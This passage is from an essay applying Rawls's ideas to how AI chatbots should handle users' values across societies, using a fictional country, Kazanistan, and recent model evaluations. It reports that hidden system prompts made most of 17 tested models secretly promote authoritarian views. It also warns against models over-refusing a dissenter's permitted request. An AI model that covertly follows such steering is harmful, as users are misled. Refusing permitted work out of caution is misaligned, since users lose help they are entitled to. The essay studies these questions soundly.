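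The language of the question made a smaller difference. For the same stated country, Claude's advice was about 0.14 points more group-minded in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was about 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice varied with the stated country but showed no clear effect of language.

### Chinese and American models

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten Chinese and ten American models on 19 World Values Survey questions about what is justifiable and on a 36-item questionnaire about moral values. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, even though China requires public AI services to uphold official values. On the survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models.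 Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, moved the answers only slightly closer to those of Chinese people.

The models resembled Americans mainly because they accepted homosexuality and casual sex, disapproved of corporal punishment and put great weight on caring for others. Authority did not cause this lean towards Americans, which grew when Haslett and colleagues removed the questions about authority or loyalty. They can only speculate about why Chinese models share it, but they point out that about half the text on the internet is in English and that Chinese companies may have trained their models partly on the output of American ones.

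Differences between individual models are larger under other methods. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen closely matched Chinese values, including a high score for "power distance", the acceptance of unequal power. DeepSeek, another Chinese model, scored low on this measure, much like the American models.

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes, such as submission to authority and support for harming people whom the authorities condemn. Here too, a model's country of origin was a poor guide to its attitudes. The three that stood out as most authoritarian were Grok 4.1 from the United States, EuroLLM from the European Union and GigaChat from Russia.

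A model's Chinese origin matters more when a question concerns the Chinese state. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on politically sensitive Chinese topics to DeepSeek-R1, whose answers differed from those of mostly Western comparison models in all ten categories. Its answers on sensitive American topics did not differ. A version of DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon's servers did not differ from the comparison models on the Chinese topics either, so users of the same model may get different political answers depending on who runs it.

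*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an exploratory test. DeepSeek's moral judgments differed most from those of four Western models when the scenario was in Mandarin and concerned institutions.

### Which liberties models defend

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, study values closer to Rawls's list. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and translated them into seven other languages. They then scored eleven models' answers from 1 (strongly rejects the limit) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

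The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. They were least accepting of limits on freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition before the law, and most accepting of limits on property, free movement and education. This partly resembles Rawls's ranking of liberty above income. But his list of primary goods also includes personal property and free movement, and children need education to have fair opportunities.

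Models accepted far more restrictions after a natural disaster than in normal times, and civil unrest generally fell in between. Most also accepted more restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The gap between languages was largest for GPT-3.5, an old model, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Machine translation may explain part of these language differences, although the researchers checked it by translating the scenarios back into English.

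A government or business that runs a chatbot can also give the model instructions that users do not see, known as a system prompt. When instructed to defend government authority, Google's Gemma 3 27B went from an average of 2.27 to nearly 5, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4. Einwiller and colleagues instructed 17 models to promote authoritarian views secretly, and all but Claude Haiku 4.5 and YandexGPT 5 became more authoritarian. If the rulers of Kazanistan ran a chatbot, its answers about equal votes might therefore reflect their instructions more than the model's training.

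### From survey answers to behaviour

A model's survey answers may not predict what it writes for users. Einwiller and colleagues found that every model they tested often endorsed authoritarian statements in questionnaires, but only about 1 to 8 per cent of responses to realistic political requests expressed such views. Models that gave more authoritarian answers on a fixed scale were no more likely to write authoritarian texts (correlation 0.01). Longer, open answers predicted the texts better (correlation 0.65), but the comparison covered only 14 models and both correlations are very uncertain.

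*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found a similar mismatch in Switzerland. On a policy questionnaire, the answers of 66 models were closest to those of left-wing members of parliament. When nine leading models voted on 48 real referendums, their votes were near the centre overall. Two of the nine voted no 83 to 94 per cent of the time, on both progressive and conservative proposals.

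The values a model expresses also depend on the role it plays. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible choices. Some set obedience against what the researchers call emancipative values, such as autonomy and equality, and others set sacred values against secular ones. Across both kinds, models took the emancipative or secular side 80 per cent of the time when judging somebody else's conduct, 67 per cent when giving advice and 57 per cent when acting as a person's agent. A model might therefore criticise Meena's father for arranging her marriage, but be less likely to defend her autonomy if she asked it to write to him on her behalf.

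These percentages would overstate how liberal a model is if it favours second answers, because the emancipative or secular choice was nearly always the second option. The models at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly kept their places from one role to another, but some in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places.

Models also tend to agree with the statements put to them. A person who thinks children should obey will usually reject the opposite statement, but Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 56 models in which those that agreed more with statements on one side of a question also tended to agree more with statements on the other. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which tested eight models in 14 languages, concludes that putting a political questionnaire to a model once is not enough, because answers vary from one attempt to the next.

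### Whose average?

Even a model that exactly matched a country's average might not express its user's values. If 70 per cent of people rate divorce 1 and 30 per cent rate it 10, the average is 3.7, a rating nobody gave. Haslett and colleagues found that the average Chinese answers to the moral questionnaire were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

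*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) instead compares models with the full spread of each country's answers, on 101 questions in 13 countries. This comparison includes minority views, but it does not show which group a user belongs to. If most people in Meena's country want fathers to arrange marriages, advice that matches national opinion will support her father.

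### What the published rules fix

Developers also publish rules for their models. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". The company's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026. The notes also list the levels of authority from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation.

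OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how the Spec applies to national versions of ChatGPT. It calls human safety and human rights "paramount to OpenAI's mission". No version may enable persecution or mass surveillance, undermine human autonomy or erode "participation in civic processes". In OpenAI's own consumer products, a national version may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to omit information, ChatGPT must say what kind is missing and why.

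Suppose Kazanistan banned arguments for letting Christians become senior judges, and Mariam, the shopkeeper's daughter who wants that reform, asked ChatGPT for such arguments. Under this policy, ChatGPT could withhold them but would have to tell her that it was doing so. OpenAI thus lets local law restrict access to political ideas but does not let the restriction be hidden from users.

A reported plan for the United Arab Emirates would test the policy. According to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, someone who worked on the project said the government hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. It probably could not do that without changing the balance of facts. But OpenAI promises balance only in its own consumer products, so the promise might not cover a chatbot that another company offered.

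Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026 as a "detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". It sets a few absolute limits, including a ban on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. Businesses that build products on Claude, called operators, can restrict its topics and change many of its defaults, including its usual even-handedness on political questions. But they may not turn it against its users, and Claude should always tell users what it cannot help with, even if it does not say why. Users can also adjust some defaults within the limits that operators set.

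Chinese law requires generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values", under the Interim Measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued in July 2023. The measures prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and they require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief or sex. The official list of core values includes freedom, equality and democracy, but the state decides what is allowed under them.

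| Rules | What they fix | What others may change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No help with persecution, mass surveillance or eroding civic participation | Governments may restrict content by law, and national versions may change language and tone |
| Anthropic | No help in seizing illegitimate power, and no turning Claude against its users | Operators may restrict topics and alter political defaults, and users may adjust some of the rest |
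| China | No incitement against the state or socialist system, and safeguards against discrimination | Providers may design the service within these limits, but neither they nor users may waive them |

None of these rules guarantees everything on Rawls's list. OpenAI's rules come closest to protecting political participation, but a ban on eroding it does not require ChatGPT to defend equal votes where people lack them. China's prohibitions concern the state far more than the family, which may be why DeepSeek's answers on Chinese politics stand out while Chinese models answer questions about divorce much as Americans do.

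## What should an AI used across many societies treat as good for its users?

An AI used across many societies should mostly help its users act on their own commitments. It should refuse to help anyone do serious harm, and it should treat local norms as facts about a user's life, not as binding rules. It should not press the full list of primary goods on people who ask for advice, because Rawls did not intend the list to guide personal choices. This answer is still partly liberal, because it lets the user rather than her elders make the final decision.

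### Why each country's own principles are not enough

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, uses Rawls to think about alignment, the task of making AI systems act on suitable values. He looks for principles that people could fairly accept while still disagreeing about morality. He argues that developers should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines, because whoever found it could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument and would end up imposing it on them.

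AI in each country could follow that country's public principles of justice. Critics of American software that advises on parole already appeal to American ideas of fairness. Gabriel gives three reasons we may also need global principles.

1. Some societies' principles support oppression, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how people there may use AI.
2. Principles that oppress nobody still differ, and decent people often come into conflict because each side sincerely follows its own.
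3. Advanced AI may be hard to divide up by country. Governments have changed how the internet works within their borders, but its basic design is much the same everywhere.

The point about oppression is the strongest, though it does not apply to Kazanistan if Rawls is right that Kazanistan is decent. Events since 2020 have complicated the point about dividing AI by country. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) describes a planned chatbot for the United Arab Emirates fitted to local dialect, culture and law, which suggests that companies expect to localise a good deal. But Chinese models answer questions about divorce and sex much as Americans do, so a national version could use the local dialect and still give advice about marriage that few local people would give.

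Gabriel suggests human rights as common ground. People in most places agree that everyone deserves some protection from violence and has some claim to food, shelter, health care and education, and they can support these rights for African, Islamic, Western or Confucian reasons. He leaves two difficulties open. The first is that rights not to be harmed, which have wide support, give an AI little guidance about what to aim for. Rights to receive things give more guidance but have less support. The second is that human rights mainly concern how states treat people. A right to education obliges a government to provide schools, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot should encourage a particular girl to enrol.

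Gabriel also starts from the premise that people are free and equal, so Ana, the loyal subject of a hereditary king, could object to his method regardless of its results. She might still accept many of the results. A ban on torture, for example, does not depend on that premise.

Agreement among ethical guidelines for AI is weaker evidence of common ground. A review that Gabriel cites found that 84 sets of guidelines converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But private companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in the debate. People who agree on "fairness" can also mean different things by the word.

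### Four answers

A developer could train its model to promote the full liberal list, so that users everywhere hear the case for equal votes, free choice of work and offices open to all. In some countries, people may not hear that case from anyone else. Promoting the list openly would also be more candid than leaving a model with an undisclosed lean towards Western views, as many models have on marriage and the family.

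But a company would then be pressing a contested ideal on people who never agreed to it. Gabriel warns that building even a true morality into powerful technology could become a form of domination. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Positive Alignment* that no choice of values for an AI can be neutral, because some cultures explicitly reject values that look uncontroversial to people in the Enlightenment tradition, such as individual agency. More than a billion people use AI systems each month, so a slight but repeated push in one direction could change a culture more than any missionary did.

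The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Laukkonen and colleagues discuss, proposes a milder version. He wants AI in liberal democracies to help people overcome their lack of information and their biases while leaving them free to choose. Such an AI protects a user's ability to choose without telling her to value choice above obedience.

**A short list of universal minimum standards**, such as Gabriel's human rights, is easier to defend to people with opposed outlooks, and it rules out help with the worst acts. But it doesn't address most requests, because people ask chatbots about jobs, letters and quarrels far more often than about torture. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly complain that AI safety concentrates on preventing harm. A model can comply with every prohibition and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it.

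Laukkonen and colleagues would therefore add some positive values that recur across cultures: safety, relationships, the ability to act for oneself, making sense of one's life and taking part in a moral community. They admit that not everyone accepts these values and that people interpret them differently, so they propose to rely on values that at least "do not preclude" liberty and pluralism. This condition is less restrictive than it may seem. A woman who thinks she should obey her parents can meet it because she leaves others free to disagree, though a government that forbids anyone to question obedience cannot. They acknowledge that drawing the line here is a moral choice, and Ana's king might well draw it elsewhere.

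Developers who want their models to **follow local norms** can point out that users have to live in their own societies. A student in Kazanistan may lose her family's support if she follows advice that suits a student in Seattle. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the "Silicon Valley default" with models that developers can steer towards the views of particular groups and cultures. OpenAI says that AI should reflect cultural norms and values as well as local languages and laws.

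Not every member of a society shares its norms, however, and the most powerful people usually have the most say over which norms count. A model that simply matched majority opinion would side with the majority whenever a dissenter asked for help. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". He distinguishes the developers and companies that an AI serves from the people it affects, who may never have chosen to use it.

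OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) partly guards against this. In the company's own products, localisation may not override any principle above the lowest level of authority, except to comply with the law. That exception matters most when a user wants to change the law itself.

Laukkonen and colleagues prefer to let communities adapt models, as long as people can switch between versions. For example, a parent might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity. This could suit the Amish, but it raises the same problem as their schools, because the child has to live with the parent's choice. The right to switch is also of little use if a country permits only one version.

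The remaining answer is to **follow the user's own commitments**. The same AI can then help Ana write a speech in praise of her king and help a republican write a reply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason, that the company values autonomy and does not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish guidance a user has authorised from goals someone else has set for her. If Ana asks an AI to remind her to pray, it can do so every morning, but it should not decide by itself that she ought to pray more.

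Treating users' wishes as the standard has two weaknesses. People have wishes about how others should live, and an AI that served every wish would help the powerful control the weak. People's wishes may also come from pressure, or from never having had a chance of anything better. *Justice After Identity* (2026) therefore treats preferences as evidence of what an AI should do but not the final standard, and calls for a procedure to distinguish legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. An AI that follows its users' wishes also needs at least the universal floor.

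### Finding out what people value

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to distinguish what people value from what they choose. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or giving in to pressure, and a record of her choices looks the same in both cases. Written principles such as "be helpful" do not solve the problem, because a model has to guess what they mean in each new situation.

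Oliver Klingefjord and his colleagues developed a method in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When asked what they would pay attention to in such a choice, they mentioned chances for the girl to talk to mentors she trusts and ways to connect the decision with her faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether a person in that situation would become wiser by moving from one value to another. The researchers combined these judgments into a network and used it to find the values that participants together regarded as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not judged wisest.

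That is an impressive level of agreement on such a divisive subject, but all the participants were Americans, and the method may favour one side more than it appears to. A believer who thinks scripture settles the question starts the interview with a command and ends it with a list of things to consider. She may find the list helpful, but it describes how to make a choice, and her original point was that the girl had no choice to make. The interview therefore relies on Rawls's second moral power.

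Edelman and colleagues hope AI assistants could use such methods to help people hold on to their values. If a user says she wants to live healthily, the assistant might ask whether she cares about enjoying exercise or living to 95. Edelman and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably tell this kind of help from subtle manipulation. Until someone can reliably tell the difference, an assistant should ask few questions and accept the user's answers.

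### How far Rawls's ideas carry over

Rawls's list is a standard for judging institutions, not for deciding what a citizen should do with her share. If a chatbot advised Thomas, the bus driver, to stop giving to his parish because the donations lower his income, it would be treating a measure of what society owes people as a theory of how to live.

Rawls's list of primary goods is more relevant when AI does the work of an institution. Gabriel distinguishes personal assistants, commercial products and AI that becomes part of education, health care and welfare, and he expects people to choose different principles for each. If Kazanistan's government used a model to shortlist engineers and it marked women down, the model would reduce their opportunities just as a prejudiced official would.

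Rawls's case for toleration is also hard to apply to an AI, because he was asking for restraint from liberal governments. He did not ask outsiders to keep arguments from a decent society's members or to help elders control the young, and he even allowed private citizens to raise money for liberal reform there.

An AI company is not a people either. A liberal people's government answers to its voters, whereas the company has owners and customers, and nobody in Kazanistan can vote it out. It is more like the private citizens whom Rawls left free to campaign, except that no private citizen answers a whole country's questions about work and marriage. Rawls feared that contempt from abroad would breed resentment, and a foreign chatbot that lectured its users every day could have the same effect, so his reasons for restraint apply to the company to some degree even though his rule does not.

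Judged by the standard Rawls set for governments, AI companies would do worse than Kazanistan. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of its rules where respondents disagreed with it, but rejected other proposals, including one for customised political content. This form of consultation is much weaker than the kind Rawls requires. Elias, the Christian shopkeeper, can make Kazanistan's officials answer him, but he has no such claim on a company in San Francisco. LaCroix concludes that alignment needs institutions through which affected communities can contest a developer's decisions.

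Rawls's veil of ignorance might still be useful. Gabriel asks what rules for AI people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and to avoid actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want to keep opportunities for human control, and might insist that AI benefit the world's worst-off people most. Someone who could turn out to be either Ana or a dissenter would also have reason to want an AI that helps each of them live as she thinks right.

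An elder could object that his granddaughter's career is the family's business and not hers alone. Appealing to the veil of ignorance cannot answer this objection, because the veil represents family members as separate and equal persons from the start.

### Two requests from Kazanistan

Suppose Noor, who is 19 and a Muslim, has won a scholarship to study chemistry abroad. Her elders have decided she should stay and help run the family's dye works, and she asks a chatbot to write a polite letter declining the scholarship. Mariam, Elias's daughter, asks the same chatbot to help draft a protest against the rule that only Muslims may become senior judges. The table shows what the chatbot would probably do under each approach.

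| What the AI follows | Noor's letter | Mariam's protest |
|---|---|---|
| The full liberal list | Urges her to accept the scholarship | Helps, and may add a demand for equal votes that she left out |
| A short universal floor | Writes the letter unless someone is threatening her | May help, since the protest harms nobody |
| Local norms | Writes the letter, and may praise her obedience | Depends on whether "local norms" means the rulers' wishes or the country's own rules about dissent |
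| The user's commitments | Writes the letter, perhaps with one suggestion | Helps her make the argument she wants to make |

### Noor's letter

An AI that promotes the full list of primary goods would serve Noor badly. Those goods matter to whether the scholarship was open to her and whether the law would let her accept it, but they don't show that she should accept it. Even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights says only that higher education should be open to all on merit, which gives her a right to compete for a place but no duty to take one.

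Following Noor's commitments is better, but Gabriel's distinctions show that this could mean several things. Her *instruction* is to write a letter of refusal. Her *intention* is presumably to refuse without offending the university. If she has spent the past month asking about chemistry courses, her behaviour may reveal a different *preference*. Her *informed preference* might be to postpone the scholarship for a year, if she knew she could. Her long-term *interest* may lie in studying, while her *values* may require her to put her family first.

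An AI that acted on its own guess about Noor's interest would be treating her as a child. If it acted only on her instruction, it might help her give up an option she did not know she had. The AI should write the letter she asked for and mention once that some universities let students postpone. This takes her a few seconds to read and does not imply that her elders are wrong. If she ignores the suggestion, the AI should drop it, because Noor, like the woman in Cairo who trained herself to be modest, may have thought about her choice more carefully than her adviser has.

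When Noor writes "My elders decided", she may be expressing loyalty or fear, and an AI usually cannot tell which. It should not assume she is afraid merely because she obeys. But if she writes that her uncle has threatened to beat her, the universal floor applies, since even Rawls's short list of human rights includes security and freedom from forced occupation. The AI should then tell her where she might find help and warn her that her uncle may be able to read the conversation.

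The case also changes if the user is Noor's grandfather and he asks for a letter to the university in her name. Doing what the user wants would now mean helping him make her decision without her knowledge. The AI should refuse to impersonate her, but it could help him write to Noor and explain why the family needs her. He could still influence her, and she would know what he was asking.

### Mariam's protest

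Respect for decent societies is no reason to refuse Mariam's request. Rawls counts Kazanistan as decent partly because its officials must answer dissent, so even the standard he devised for nonliberal societies protects her protest. Her request still looks like the harder one for a company that wants to respect local norms, because she objects to a rule that Kazanistan regards as part of its character as a Muslim country. But a developer that trained its model to decline out of caution would make the model stricter than Kazanistan itself.

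Rawls's standard binds Kazanistan's government and does not oblige a foreign company to help anyone. But if many people write with AI, a model that helped the government draft its replies while refusing to help Mariam draft her objection would favor the government in the consultation that Rawls relies on.

Local knowledge helps the AI advise Mariam on which argument to make, because Rawls protects only dissent that stays within the country's idea of the common good. She could point out that Kazanistan has promised to respect its religious minorities and already trusts Christians with high command in the army. Officials would then find it awkward to explain why no Christian may judge a contract dispute in the highest court. Or she could argue that all citizens are equal and religion should have no bearing on public office, but officials may reply that this rejects the country's idea of the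 common good altogether. The AI should explain the difference, mention any legal risk, and let her decide.

If she chooses the argument from equal citizenship, Rawls's standard may no longer protect her, and an AI that followed local norms might stop helping. The AI should keep helping, because her letter threatens nobody and the officials who read it remain free to reject it.

Suppose the government then orders AI companies to block all such protests. The government would be silencing dissent that a decent society has to hear, so a company could not defend its compliance by appealing to Rawls. The company might still comply because otherwise it would have to leave the country, and then Noor would lose the chatbot too. That is a serious practical reason, but the company should at least tell Mariam that it won't help because of the law, as OpenAI's policy already requires.
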